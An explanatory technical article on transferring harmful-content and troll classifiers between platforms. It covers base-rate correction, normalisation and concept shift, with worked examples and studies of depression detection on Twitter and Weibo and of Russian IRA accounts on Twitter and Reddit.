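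Batch size matters too. *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024) reports that methods based on batch statistics fell to nearly random accuracy on satellite photographs when batches were very small. A moderation system that normalised posts in batches of 50 would have a similar problem. If 2% of posts are harmful, about a third of those batches contain no harmful posts and others contain several, so the same post could receive different scores depending on which other posts were in its batch.

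*Bag of Tricks for Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) finds that networks with layer or group normalisation perform better when classes are unequal in size than networks with batch normalisation. Layer and group normalisation compute their statistics within a single item, so other items do not affect them. BERT and RoBERTa use layer normalisation, so they have this problem only if a developer adds a step that pools statistics over many posts.

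### How common is harm in practice?

Harmful content could realistically make up 50% of the data from one platform and 2% from another, mainly because researchers build training datasets to contain plenty of it. The table lists published figures from the studies described earlier.

| Collection | How researchers chose the items | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent to OpenAI's models | Random sample | 0.17% hateful |
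| Tweets from one day in 2022 | Random samples by language and country | 0.7% hateful on average |
| Users of the forum Boards.ie | All users | 14% banned |
| Comments in two communities that moved from Reddit to Voat | Posts in those communities | 30% and 36% toxic |
| Waseem dataset of tweets | Research dataset | 27% abusive |
| HatEval dataset of tweets | Research dataset | 42% abusive |
| Davidson dataset of tweets | Search for words from a hate-speech lexicon | 83% abusive |

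These shares are only roughly comparable because the definitions differ. Toxicity is broader than hate speech, and the Voat figures come from a classifier rather than human annotators. The Twitter sample also predates the company's change of ownership in October 2022, so the present share could be different. Even so, the share of abuse in each of the three research datasets of tweets is at least 38 times the share of hate speech in the random samples, and a broader definition is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

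A developer can therefore create a large difference in base rates without changing platforms. Suppose the bell curves from the worked example describe tweets, and the developer computes the source statistics from a dataset that is 42% abusive, like HatEval. The developer then runs the classifier on ordinary tweets, 0.7% of which are hateful, and normalises them with their own statistics. The classifier would flag 41% of benign tweets, and about one flag in 60 would be correct.

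Base rates usually differ much less between random samples. In the 2022 tweets, the rates of hate quoted earlier ranged from 0.2% for Kenya to 1.7% for India. In the same example, z-scoring between two platforms with those base rates would move a threshold of 2 to 1.75. On the platform with less hate, the share of benign posts flagged would rise from 2.3% to 4.0%, and precision would fall from 8% to 5%. Moderators would have more benign posts to review, but normalisation could still be worthwhile if posting habits on the two platforms differ enough.

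## Can a difference in base rates be corrected without labels from the new platform?

An operator can correct for a difference in base rates without labelling any target posts if harmful posts look the same on both platforms and benign posts do too. The operator needs a classifier, some labelled source posts that were not used in training, and a large sample of unlabelled target posts. The correction can adjust the threshold, the data used for alignment or the statistics used for normalisation. All three adjustments become less reliable when harmful or benign posts also look different on the two platforms.

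### Estimating the base rate from the flags

In the example with base rates of 50% and 2%, the classifier on raw features catches 97.7% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 2.3% of benign ones. The operator can measure both rates on the source. On the target, the classifier flags 4.18% of all posts. If b is the target's unknown base rate, then

share flagged = recall × b + false positive rate × (1 − b)

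and therefore

b = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

With unrounded rates, this gives (4.18 − 2.28) ÷ (97.72 − 2.28), or 2%. Counting the flags alone would have given 4.18%, more than twice the true figure.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this to any number of classes. Their confusion matrix C records the share of source posts with each combination of predicted and true label, and μ lists the share of target posts that receive each prediction. They then compute

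w = C⁻¹μ

Each entry of w is a class's share of the target divided by its share of the source. In the example, w is 0.04 for harmful posts (2% ÷ 50%) and 1.96 for benign ones (98% ÷ 50%).

The method requires pure label shift, source data that include every class found on the target, and an invertible matrix. For two classes, the matrix is invertible when the classifier flags harmful and benign posts at different rates. A poor classifier makes the estimate noisier, but Lipton and colleagues prove that under these conditions the estimate converges to the true value as both samples grow, even if the classifier is biased or its scores are not accurate probabilities.

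Noise in the measured error rates matters when harm is rare. Suppose the operator measures the error rates on 500 harmful and 500 benign source posts, then counts flags among 10,000 target posts. The 95% range for the estimated base rate runs from about 0.6% to 3.4%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, since only about 11 of the 500 benign posts are flagged. Collecting more unlabelled target posts would hardly narrow the range.

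### Expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation (EM) estimates the target's base rate from the classifier's probabilities instead of its flags. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) describes the method. The first estimate is the source's base rate. Each round corrects every target item's probability for the current estimate, then averages the corrected probabilities to get the next one. The rounds continue until the estimate stops changing. In the example, it goes from 50% to 5.3%, 2.4%, 2.1% and then 2.0%.

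Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on artificial data with two equally common classes, then changed the proportions in the test data. When one class made up 10% of the test items, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method 18.1%. Correcting the outputs with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true proportions. On medical records of diabetes, where the true share was 20%, EM estimated 24.8% and accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.3%.

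Both methods overestimated the rarer class in these two tests, and the researchers did not try shares below 10%. An error of five percentage points would be far more serious on a platform where 1% of posts are harmful. The confusion-matrix method may also have been at a disadvantage because the researchers measured its error rates on the training data, where classifiers usually make fewer mistakes.

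EM needs accurate probabilities, which neural networks often don't provide without further calibration. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang (2026) revises the estimate of the base rates after each item and reports better results than EM on two image collections, at several levels of label shift.

### Correcting the odds and the threshold

Once the operator has estimated the target's base rate, Bayes' rule gives the correction. The base-rate odds of harmful content are 1 to 1 on the source and 1 to 49 on the target, so the operator divides the classifier's odds for each post by 49. A post is then more likely harmful than benign only if the classifier's original probability was above 98%, rather than above 50%.

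In raw units, the log odds on the source are 4x − 8, where x is the feature. Subtracting the natural logarithm of 49, about 3.89, moves the threshold, where the log odds equal zero, from 2 to 2.97. Among 10,000 target posts, the classifier now catches 170 of the 200 harmful ones and flags 14 benign ones. Precision rises from 47% to about 92%, while recall falls from 97.7% to 85%.

The new threshold minimises the total number of errors. An operator who considers a missed threat worse than a false alarm can choose a lower threshold and still use the corrected probabilities to predict how many flags will be correct.

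The correction relies on the classifier's highest scores, where calibration is hard to check. If posts with a score of 0.98 are harmful only 90% of the time on the source platform, their corrected probability on the target platform should be about 16%, not the 50% calculated from the score.

### When extra false positives look like extra harm

Suppose benign users on the new platform swear more, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of their posts instead of 2.3%. It then flags 6.85% of all posts. The confusion-matrix formula counts the increase as harmful posts and estimates a base rate of 4.8%, although the true rate is still 2%. Each percentage point added to the false-positive rate raises the estimate by about one point, however rare harm is. If the true base rate were 0.7%, the formula would give 3.5%, five times too high.

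A poor estimate of the base rate can still lead to a better threshold. If the extra false positives arise because all benign posts score 0.36 higher, the estimate of 4.8% moves the threshold from 2 to 2.75. This raises precision from 29% to 69%, while knowing the true base rate would have raised it to 80%. Such an estimate is more misleading when an operator publishes it as a measure of how much harm the platform contains.

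Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, show how much the assumption matters on real platforms. They estimated the weekly share of toxic comments about news stories on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube throughout 2022. They interpreted Perspective's scores for those weeks using crowdworkers' labels for about 1,150 comments from each platform, all posted in August 2021. One estimate assumed label shift, and the other assumed that a comment with a given score was as likely to be toxic as it had been in August 2021.

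Towards the end of the year, Twitter appeared less toxic than Reddit under the label-shift assumption and more toxic under the other. The choice of assumption affected the estimates far more than sampling error did.

Perspective began returning lower scores in May 2022, which allowed a further, unplanned test. Wu and Resnick recalibrated the new version on the same labelled comments, but the label-shift estimates still dropped sharply, while the other estimates changed little. A sudden and lasting fall in toxicity on all three platforms is unlikely, so the drop counts against assuming label shift for toxic comments. This result also fits the causal argument that readers judge a comment by its words. But the test compares each platform only with itself over time. The relation between score and toxicity did differ between platforms, with a comment scored 0.5 more likely to be toxic on YouTube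 than on the other two.

Wu and Resnick also simulated what happens when the assumption is wrong. With a weak classifier, the label-shift method estimated that 98% of items were positive when the true share was 33%. With a strong classifier, it estimated 63% when the true share was 60%. The choice of assumption therefore matters less when the classifier is stronger.

We cannot always tell from unlabelled posts which assumption is right. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) analyses label shift combined with covariate shift. Under this combination, every post's odds of harm still change by the same factor, so a classifier that ranks posts correctly on the source also does so on the target. But Tasche notes that the factor cannot be determined from the target's features without further constraints.

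In the running example, two explanations fit the unlabelled posts perfectly but imply different base rates. If the platforms differ only by covariate shift, the source probabilities remain correct and their average on the target, 5.3%, is the base rate. If the platforms differ only by label shift, the base rate is 2%.

Some methods add a constraint that suits moderation. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* assumes that each class consists of several unknown subclasses, and that only their proportions change between source and target. Hate speech could fit this assumption if religious and ethnic hatred each looked the same everywhere, but religious hatred was more common in India and ethnic hatred in Kenya. The method would still fail if the target contained a kind of hatred absent from the source.

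Estimation can also fail to reveal that one set of annotators never uses a category. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) reports such a case with tumour types, where none of the estimation and detection procedures it tested showed that a class was missing from the target's annotation standard. The researchers had to find this in the documentation.

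### Reweighting the source before aligning it

Correcting the threshold does not help if the platforms' features also need aligning, for instance because members of one platform write longer posts. Ordinary alignment would then mix up harmful and benign posts because the base rates differ. Tachet des Combes and colleagues address this by weighting each source post by the w for its class before comparing the platforms.

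In the example, each harmful source post counts as 0.04 posts and each benign one as 1.96. The weighted source then has the same base rate (2%), mean (0.08) and standard deviation (1.15) as the target. Z-scoring both platforms with these statistics leaves the threshold at 2 in raw units.

The method aims for generalised label shift, which means that harmful posts have the same distribution of learned features on both platforms, and so do benign posts, even if the original posts look different. If this holds, the overall distribution of features on the target platform matches that of the weighted source. A match between the overall distributions also implies generalised label shift when harmful and benign posts occupy separate regions of the feature space. If the classes overlap, the overall distributions can match even though the features of harmful posts differ between the platforms.

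Tachet des Combes and colleagues also bound the difference between the classifier's error rates on the two platforms. For two classes,

difference in error ≤ 2 × |b_source − b_target| × E + 2 × Δ

where E is the higher of the source's false positive rate and miss rate, and Δ is the larger of the changes in those two rates between platforms. Generalised label shift makes Δ zero, and the example's bound is then 2.2 percentage points. If the target's false positive rate is 5%, the bound rises to 7.6 points.

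In practice, the researchers estimate w from the confusion matrix during training and update it after every pass through the data. They tested this on image tasks after removing 70% of the source images from half of the classes. The table shows accuracy on the target.

| Task | No adaptation | DANN | DANN with estimated weights | DANN with true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
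| Computer-generated to real images | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| Household objects in four visual styles | 51.3 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

Reweighting with estimated weights achieved most of the improvement that the true weights would have. On the original datasets, whose classes were more balanced, it improved DANN by only 1 to 3 points. On the digits, nearly all the benefit came from weighting the comparison between platforms rather than the classifier's training.

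These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported each run's best accuracy on the target, which an operator could not identify without labels. Garg and colleagues used only source data to decide when to stop training. In their much larger comparison, the reweighted methods often performed worse than an unadapted classifier when class proportions changed severely.

Garg and colleagues did better with a simpler procedure. They balanced the source classes, used the classifier's current predictions to draw a balanced sample from the target, aligned the two, and then corrected the output for the estimated base rate. This often improved accuracy by 2 to 10 points when class proportions changed a lot, and lowered it by less than half a point when they stayed the same. It also restored the accuracy of methods that recompute normalising statistics on the target. On the toxic comments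 described earlier, however, correcting only the output, without alignment, worked best.

Balancing a sample by the classifier's guesses is less promising when harm is rare. In the running example, only 4% of the z-scored classifier's flags are correct, so a sample of half flagged and half unflagged posts would be only 2% harmful. The raw classifier's more accurate flags would raise the share to 23%, still far from half.

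The evidence from both groups is limited because they changed class proportions by adding or removing labelled items, which leaves the appearance of each class unchanged. Wu and Resnick point out that this kind of sampling favours estimators that assume label shift. Between real platforms, the appearance of each class may also differ.

Nguyen and colleagues avoid estimating the base rate. Their method, CASUAL, compares only the range of feature values that each class covers, not how often each value occurs. Harmful posts can cover the same range whether they make up 2% of a platform or 50%. But comparing the classes requires predicting which posts on the new platform are harmful, so wrong predictions can still distort the comparison.

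Aligning the features within each class, even perfectly, does not correct the threshold for a different base rate. Luo and Ren stress that a classifier can remain biased towards the source's base rate after feature alignment. In the example, the raw features already match within each class, but the threshold has to move from 2 to 2.97 to minimise errors.

### Normalising on benign posts

The most direct remedy is to calculate the normalising statistics from harmless posts only. Medical laboratories do something similar when they base the normal range for a blood test on healthy people. Researchers who detect emotion in speech sometimes normalise each speaker's voice using neutral recordings, so that frequent anger does not become part of that speaker's baseline.

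In the example, benign posts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on both platforms. Normalising with these values keeps the threshold at 2, whatever the base rates are. The operator can compute the benign mean and standard deviation on the source from its labels, but the target has no labels. If harm is rare on the target, the median of all its posts is a good substitute for the benign mean. If benign scores also follow a bell curve, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of all posts, divided by 1.35, approximates the benign standard deviation.

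| Statistics from the source | Statistics from the target | Threshold in the target's raw units | Harmful posts caught | Benign posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation of all posts | Mean and standard deviation of all posts | 0.08 | nearly 100% | 47% |
| Median and percentiles of all posts | Median and percentiles of all posts | 0.03 | nearly 100% | 49% |
| Mean and standard deviation of benign posts | Mean and standard deviation of benign posts | 2 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
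| Mean and standard deviation of benign posts | Median and percentiles of all posts | 2.07 | 97.3% | 1.9% |

Using the median on both platforms fails because half the source posts are harmful. Existing labels solve this problem on the source by identifying the benign posts. If half the target's posts were harmful instead, its operator would need another way to find benign posts, such as looking at long-standing accounts that moderators trust. Those accounts could be unrepresentative, since newcomers may post differently without doing any harm.

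Normalising on benign posts can also correct the base-rate estimate. When the true base rate is 2% and the target's benign posts all score 0.36 higher, the formula gives 4.8% without normalisation. Normalising on benign posts brings the false positive rate back to 2.3% and the base-rate estimate to 1.9%. Normalising with the median and percentiles of all target posts instead gives an estimate of 1.5%. Both estimates are much closer to the true rate, so it makes sense to normalise before estimating the base rate and correcting the odds.

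These figures assume that harmful posts keep their original scores. If harmful posts also score 0.36 higher, normalising on benign posts removes the whole difference, and the results are even better than these figures. But if harmful posts score lower on the target platform, statistics from benign posts cannot show it. The classifier would still wrongly flag the expected share of benign posts, but it would miss more harmful ones.

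## What happens when the same behaviour points the other way?

If heavy posting is typical of trolls on one platform and of ordinary members on another, a classifier trained on the first platform will rank accounts on the second in the wrong order. Per-platform normalisation cannot correct this concept shift, because the usual formulas don't change how a platform's accounts rank on each feature. Sometimes normalisation makes the problem worse by removing the information that would have let one classifier work on both platforms.

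### A perfect alignment with every label wrong

Zhao and colleagues construct the simplest example. A single feature is spread evenly from −1 to 0 on the source and from 1 to 2 on the target. Items have the label 1, which here can stand for "harmful", if their values are above −½ on the source or below 1½ on the target.

These numbers could describe posting rates, if each value x stands for 20x + 20 posts a day. The source is then a forum where members make 0 to 20 posts a day, and the trolls are the busier half, with 10 to 20. The target is a chat site where members make 40 to 60 posts a day, and the trolls are the quieter half, with 40 to 50. A single rule on the raw counts, flagging members who make between 10 and 50 posts a day, catches every troll on both platforms and no one else.

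Zhao and colleagues then add 1 to every source value and subtract 1 from every target value. The feature now ranges evenly from 0 to 1 on both platforms, so the alignment is perfect. Min-max scaling and quantiles give the same result, and z-scores match the platforms just as closely. But the source's trolls are now in the upper half of the range and the target's trolls are in the lower half. Whatever label a classifier gives to a value, it is right on one platform and wrong on the other. For every possible classifier, therefore,

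source error + target error = 1

A classifier that labels every account correctly on the source platform mislabels every account on the target, so its AUC falls from 1 to 0.

Half the accounts on each platform are trolls, so unequal base rates do not cause this failure, and correcting for them would not help. The classifier that is perfect on the source flags half the target's accounts, and every flag is wrong. The confusion-matrix method would still correctly estimate that half the target's accounts are trolls.

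The example somewhat overstates the advantage of raw features. A developer with labels only from the forum could not learn the upper limit of 50, because nobody there posts more than 20 times a day. The classifier would more likely learn the rule "more than 10 posts a day", which flags everyone on the chat site and is wrong about half of them. That is better than being wrong about all of them, but still useless. Raw features have an advantage when the developer also has some labels from the chat site, because one classifier can then fit both platforms. With normalised features, the developer would also have to include each account's platform as an input.

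### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal the reversal

Suppose there is a second chat site where members also make 40 to 60 posts a day, but the trolls are the busier half. The normalised classifier would label every account there correctly. Without labels, the two chat sites look identical, so any method that uses labelled source accounts and unlabelled target accounts will produce the same classifier for both, however many unlabelled accounts it uses. Accounts with the same posting rate have opposite labels on the two sites, so the classifier's error rates on them add up to 1, and it misclassifies at least half the accounts on at least one site.

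*Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a similar example with two features, where no amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data can show which feature to rely on. For the same reason, an operator cannot measure the loss of accuracy from these data alone. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that estimating an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target requires assumptions about the shift. Those assumptions must be strong enough that only one P(Y | X) for the target is consistent with them, the source data and the target's features.

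These results do not contradict the corrections for unequal base rates. As *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, assuming covariate shift or label shift narrows the possible targets before anyone collects a target label. Either assumption rules out a reversal, so if one has happened, the guarantees that depend on the assumption no longer apply.

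An operator who knows roughly what share of posts is harmful can sometimes detect a reversal. In the earlier example with bell curves, half the source's posts are harmful and the threshold is 2. Suppose that on the target, where 2% of posts are harmful, benign posts score around 4 and harmful ones around 0. The raw classifier then flags 96% of all posts, and an operator who knows that most posts are benign will suspect a fault. Normalisation removes this warning sign, because with z-scores the classifier flags 52% of posts, close to the 48% it would have flagged if the feature had kept its direction.

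### One reversed feature among several

Real classifiers combine many features, and usually only some of them reverse. Suppose two independent features each separate harmful accounts from benign ones by 1.5 standard deviations on the source platform. Each feature alone has an AUC of 0.86, and their sum has an AUC of 0.93. If the second feature reverses on the target platform, harmful and benign accounts have the same average sum there, and its AUC falls to 0.5.

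Both features are as informative as before. Dropping the second would restore an AUC of 0.86, and changing its sign would restore 0.93. But the developer needs labels from the target platform to know which feature to change.

### Depressed users on Twitter and Weibo

Shen, Jia and colleagues (2018) tested this remedy on two real platforms in *Cross-Domain Depression Detection via Harvesting Social Media*. They wanted to recognise depressed users of Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, with a classifier trained mainly on Twitter data. Depression is not harmful content, but the classifier used the kinds of account features that bot detectors use. The researchers used Twitter data because depressed users were harder to find on Weibo. A search for people who wrote that they had been diagnosed with depression found 481 users in 100 million random tweets, but the same search on Weibo found only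 142.

The Twitter data, on 1,394 depressed users and 1,394 others, came from *Depression Detection via Harvesting Social Media* (2017), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. For Weibo, the researchers searched 400 million posts, checked the matches by hand and collected 580 depressed users and 580 others. They described each user by 60 features available on both platforms, such as follower count, emotional words, the colours in pictures and when the user posted. Half the users in each dataset were depressed, so there was no label shift. Both datasets also used a self-reported diagnosis to label users as depressed.

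Some features differed only in scale. A user with 128 followers ranked near the middle on Twitter but above only 14% of users on Weibo. Other features changed direction. Depressed users posted less than other users on Twitter but more on Weibo. The dataset totals imply that depressed users averaged 209 posts on Twitter, compared with 803 for other users, and 78 on Weibo, compared with 53. The number of positive words and the saturation of images also related to depression differently on the two platforms.

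Shen and colleagues attribute these reversals to culture. The sampling may have contributed too, since the Weibo posts date from 2009 to 2012 and the Twitter posts run until 2016. Whatever the cause, a transferred classifier gives these behaviours the wrong sign.

The researchers compared min-max scaling and z-scores with their own alignment method, which stretches and shifts each platform's values until the two histograms overlap as closely as possible. It minimises the Bhattacharyya distance,

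−ln [sum of √(pᵢ × qᵢ) over all intervals]

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of Twitter and Weibo users in interval i. The distance is zero when the histograms are identical. The method also sets the Weibo median to 0 and fixes the distance between two quantiles of the Twitter values, so that a few extreme accounts cannot determine the scale. It uses no labels.

The next table gives F1 on Weibo. Every row except the first uses labels from 280 Weibo users, and the researchers tested on the other 880.

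| Classifier | Min-max | Z-scores | Quantile-based alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Twitter, applied directly | 34.3 | 58.6 | 68.0 |
| Trained on Twitter, reversed features flipped | 66.6 | 72.3 | 77.6 |
| Trained on Twitter, then trained further on Weibo | 61.2 | 73.0 | 75.9 |
| Trained on Weibo only, shared features | 60.5 | 68.2 | 72.0 |
| Trained on Weibo only, all Weibo features | 64.2 | 70.1 | 73.3 |

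The better alignment raised F1 from 34.3 with direct transfer to 68.0. But when half the users are depressed, labelling everyone as depressed gives an F1 of 66.7. Even the best label-free transfer therefore barely beat that rule, and it did worse than a network trained on only 280 Weibo users.

Shen and colleagues corrected the reversed features by replacing each aligned value x with −x. The aligned values are roughly symmetric around 0, so flipping a feature hardly changes its distribution, and the platforms stay aligned. For the same reason, they could not have worked out which features to flip from unlabelled data on Weibo users.

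With 60 features there are 2⁶⁰ combinations of signs, more than a quintillion, so the researchers could not try them all. They went through the features in random order and flipped a feature's sign only if that improved performance on the 280 labelled users by more than a small margin. The best choice for one feature can depend on the signs of the others, so they repeated the search up to 50 times and kept the best combination.

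With quantile-based alignment, flipping the signs raised F1 from 68.0 to 77.6. Training on Weibo alone scored 5.6 points lower with the same features and 4.3 points lower with 18 additional features available only on Weibo, so the Twitter data were worth using once the signs were right. But ordinary further training on the same 280 labels reached 75.9, and scores varied by one or two points between runs, so most of the benefit came from the local labels rather than from flipping.

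Changing a feature's sign helps only when its relationship to the label is reversed on the target. If posting rate has nothing to do with depression there, it adds noise with either sign, and the developer should drop it. If very quiet and very busy accounts are both suspicious, neither sign is right. Further training can handle both cases, but it needs more labels because it estimates many weights instead of choosing between two signs for each feature.

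### Russian trolls on Twitter and Reddit

In a more recent study of harmful accounts, Tian and Rizoiu trained classifiers to distinguish the Twitter accounts of Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA) from ordinary ones, then tested them on Reddit without using any Reddit labels. The agency behaved quite differently on Reddit. The 944 suspected IRA accounts that Reddit listed in April 2018 had posted most often in r/funny, a community for jokes, rather than in a political one.

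The main classifier used only the time of each action and whether it was a post, a reply or a repost. The table gives its AUC on Reddit and the AUCs of classifiers that used only some of these features or used the text instead. The test set contained 96 IRA accounts and about 160 ordinary accounts with similar posting volumes.

| Features | What they measure | AUC on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Full timing and action profile | All the groups below except volume | 0.938 |
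| Action mix | Shares of posts, replies and reposts | 0.951 |
| Hour of day | Share of activity in each hour | 0.924 |
| Schedule | How far activity concentrates on certain hours and weekdays | 0.793 |
| Pace | Gaps between actions | 0.718 |
| Volume | Posts per active day | 0.665 |
| Text embeddings | Content of posts | 0.812 |

A profile classifier trained on Reddit itself reached 0.986, about 0.05 higher than the one transferred from Twitter. A text classifier trained on Reddit reached 0.980, which was 0.17 higher than its transferred version. The IRA wrote different things for different audiences but kept a similar daily timetable.

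### Posting volume and pace

The volume result in the table doesn't show the reversal between platforms, because Tian and Rizoiu had chosen ordinary accounts that posted about as much as the IRA accounts. When they used all 663 ordinary Reddit accounts, the AUC of posting volume was 0.125. Ranking busier accounts as more suspicious, which works on Twitter, put the IRA account first in only one of every eight pairs of an IRA account and an ordinary one.

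IRA accounts on Twitter averaged about 2,500 recorded actions, compared with 117 for ordinary accounts. On Reddit the pattern reversed, with IRA accounts averaging 111 and ordinary accounts about 6,200. Some of the Reddit gap reflects how the researchers collected the accounts, since the ordinary group included many heavy commenters. A different sample of ordinary users might have shown a weaker reversal.

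No increasing rescaling of volume could have changed the AUC of 0.125. Reversing the score would have raised it to 0.875, so volume is one of the more informative features on Reddit. But an operator with only Twitter labels would have had no reason to reverse the score.

For pace, Tian and Rizoiu tried a sophisticated form of per-platform normalisation. On each platform, they trained a neural network on ordinary accounts to predict the distribution of the next gap between actions from the gaps before it. They then converted each observed gap into its quantile in that distribution, U, and rescaled it as

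τ = −ln(1 − U)

An account that posts at its platform's usual pace should have an average τ of about 1, and a faster account should have a lower average. The remedy recommended earlier for unequal base rates is to use only ordinary accounts as the reference.

On Twitter, this measure separated the study's four state-linked operations from ordinary accounts with AUCs of 0.93 to 0.99. The operations had average values between 0.31 and 0.45. On Reddit, six IRA accounts held out for testing averaged 0.997, almost exactly the pace of ordinary users. Across the 64 IRA accounts with enough activity to measure, the AUC was 0.50.

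That AUC of 0.50 also depended on the comparison group, which was ordinary accounts with between 30 and 1,000 actions. Against the original group, which included many heavy commenters, the AUC was 0.26, so the same IRA accounts looked unusually slow instead of ordinary. An operator who normalises posting pace could get a useless feature or a reversed one, depending on which members count as ordinary.

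A classifier using four measures of pace, without per-platform rescaling, had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.85 on the same 64 IRA accounts, though with different ordinary accounts. But adding these measures to a classifier based on hour of day and schedule lowered its AUC on the main test set by 0.12 to 0.18.

### Why the hour of day kept its meaning

Tian and Rizoiu standardised every feature in the successful profile with the mean and standard deviation of the Twitter training accounts, then used the same constants on Reddit instead of normalising each platform separately. An account that made 10% of its posts between 09:00 and 10:00 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) therefore had the same value for that hour on either platform.

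Posting hour carried over because the IRA's staff worked in St Petersburg and posted mostly during Moscow office hours, 06:00 to 15:00 UTC, and using Reddit did not change their shifts. The features also record shares of activity, so they do not depend directly on how much an account posts.

The feature also depends on ordinary users, whose activity on both platforms was spread over the day differently from that of an office in Russia. If most members of the target platform lived in Russia, Moscow office hours would be normal and the feature would lose most of its value. Normalising it against those members would make IRA accounts look average, which would be accurate but would not help to find them.

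The feature detects a posting schedule rather than a particular organisation. Classifiers trained on the posting hours of an Iranian operation, which overlap with Moscow's, ranked the Reddit IRA accounts with AUCs of 0.79 and 0.88. Those trained on a Venezuelan operation, which kept later hours, scored only 0.56 and 0.38. The ordinary Reddit accounts that the classifier wrongly flagged tended to be much more active on weekdays than at weekends, as people who post from work would be.

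Action mix had an even higher AUC than hour of day, but for a less dependable reason. The IRA's Reddit accounts mostly started threads, while the ordinary accounts in the comparison mostly commented. Quartz's *How to avoid an election 2020 misinformation nightmare* describes one such IRA account, BlackToLive, which posted content from its own website in four Reddit communities. Classifiers trained on the action mix of three of the Twitter operations had AUCs of about 0.94 on Reddit because they treated a high share of original posts as a sign of an operation. The classifier trained on the Chinese operation treated it as a sign of an ordinary account, so its AUC was 0.06 and it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round.

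A single user's role can also change between platforms. Tian and Rizoiu found six pairs of Twitter and Reddit accounts that shared a name and were active enough to compare. In one pair, original posts made up 99% of activity on Twitter and 16% on Reddit.

### A good ranking with an unusable cutoff

Even the successful features did not provide a threshold that worked on both platforms. A threshold chosen on Reddit flagged 99% of ordinary Twitter accounts. However, a classifier trained on Reddit timing features still ranked Twitter accounts well, with an AUC of 0.90.

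An operator can avoid this by choosing the cutoff from the target platform's ordinary accounts, for example so that it flags 5% of them. This is per-platform normalisation applied to the final score instead of the separate features. It doesn't change how accounts are ranked, so it can neither correct a reversed ranking nor damage a good one.

On Reddit, a cutoff that flagged 5% of ordinary accounts caught between 43% and 68% of the IRA accounts, depending on the type of classifier. If one account in 1,000 belonged to an influence operation, at most about one flag in 75 would be correct. The scores could help investigators decide which accounts to examine first, but could not justify automatic bans.

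The evidence also comes from a single operation. Of the 944 accounts that Reddit listed, Tian and Rizoiu could recover activity for 146, and 96 had enough for the main test. The recoverable accounts tended to be the more active ones, and all of them belonged to a campaign that Reddit had already caught. An operation could remove the signal that transferred best by scheduling its posts for American evenings, and Tian and Rizoiu have not yet tested how well the method works after such changes.

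### Transferring the content of troll posts

Content is harder to transfer than posting hours, partly because each campaign writes differently. In *Content-Based Features Predict Social Media Influence Operations* (2020), Alizadeh, Shapiro and colleagues studied Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan campaigns on Twitter and the Russian campaign on Reddit. They trained classifiers month by month to distinguish troll posts from those of ordinary American users, using features such as word count, timing and how a post related to what others were posting. One of their five tasks was to recognise trolls on one platform using training data from another.

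The cross-platform result is weaker than Alizadeh and colleagues suggest when they conclude that content features perform well across countries, periods and platforms. Tian and Rizoiu cite a macro F1 of 0.60 for the transfer from Twitter to Reddit, and got 0.55 when they rebuilt the classifier. Random guessing would score about 0.49 at the ratio they used for training, one troll post for every two ordinary posts. Averaging the rebuilt classifier's scores over each account's posts gave an AUC of 0.743, which is useful for ranking accounts but well below the 0.938 of the timing and action profile.

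In *Are Influence Campaigns Trolling Your Social Media Feeds?*, a *Washington Post* article, Alizadeh and colleagues describe how the signs of trolling varied between campaigns. Russian trolls shared unusual links and sometimes mentioned national politicians in posts about local news. Venezuelan trolls retweeted only certain people and topics. After 463 experiments, the researchers had found no stable set of characteristics that would detect every campaign.

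The signs also changed within each campaign. Classifiers could usually recognise a campaign's posts in the following month, but they did progressively worse on later posts. An operator who relies on content therefore needs recent examples from the campaign, even if the classifier is used only on the platform where it was trained.

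## What if the platforms disagree about what counts as harmful?

One platform may forbid a post that another allows. The post's features are identical on both platforms, so rescaling or aligning them cannot help. The main alternative is to give a language model the target platform's written policy along with each post. In tests from 2025 and 2026, such models often changed their decisions correctly when the policy changed, but they made many mistakes, especially when rules had exceptions.

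### One insult under two sets of rules

Suppose two platforms receive the same 10,000 posts, and 1,000 contain a particular insult. The source platform bans the insult and the target platform allows it. A classifier that makes no mistakes on the source will flag all 1,000 posts, so it will wrongly flag 10% of posts on the target.

Suppose the platforms label posts differently, but every feature has the same distribution on both. The means, standard deviations and quantiles are then equal, so normalisation gives each post the same values on either platform. More elaborate alignment methods have no difference in distribution to correct. This is concept shift in the strict sense, because the distribution of features, P(X), stays fixed while the probability of a label given those features, P(Y | X), changes.

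No single classifier of these posts can be right on both platforms. Whichever label it gives a disputed post is wrong on one of them, so

source error + target error ≥ share of posts that the platforms label differently

The right-hand side is 10% in this example.

Unlabelled posts do not reveal the problem. Suppose both platforms also ban threats, which appear in another 200 posts. The classifier flags 12% of posts on each platform, so the confusion-matrix method estimates that 12% of the target's posts are harmful. The true figure is 2%, and only one in six flagged posts is actually harmful by the target's rules. AUC on the target is still about 0.95, because most of the benign posts contain neither a threat nor the insult.

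A developer can reduce the problem by training the classifier to give separate scores for insults and threats, so that each operator can decide which to act on. This works if the platforms' rules follow the same categories. A score for insults would not be enough for a platform that allows insults against politicians but not against other members.

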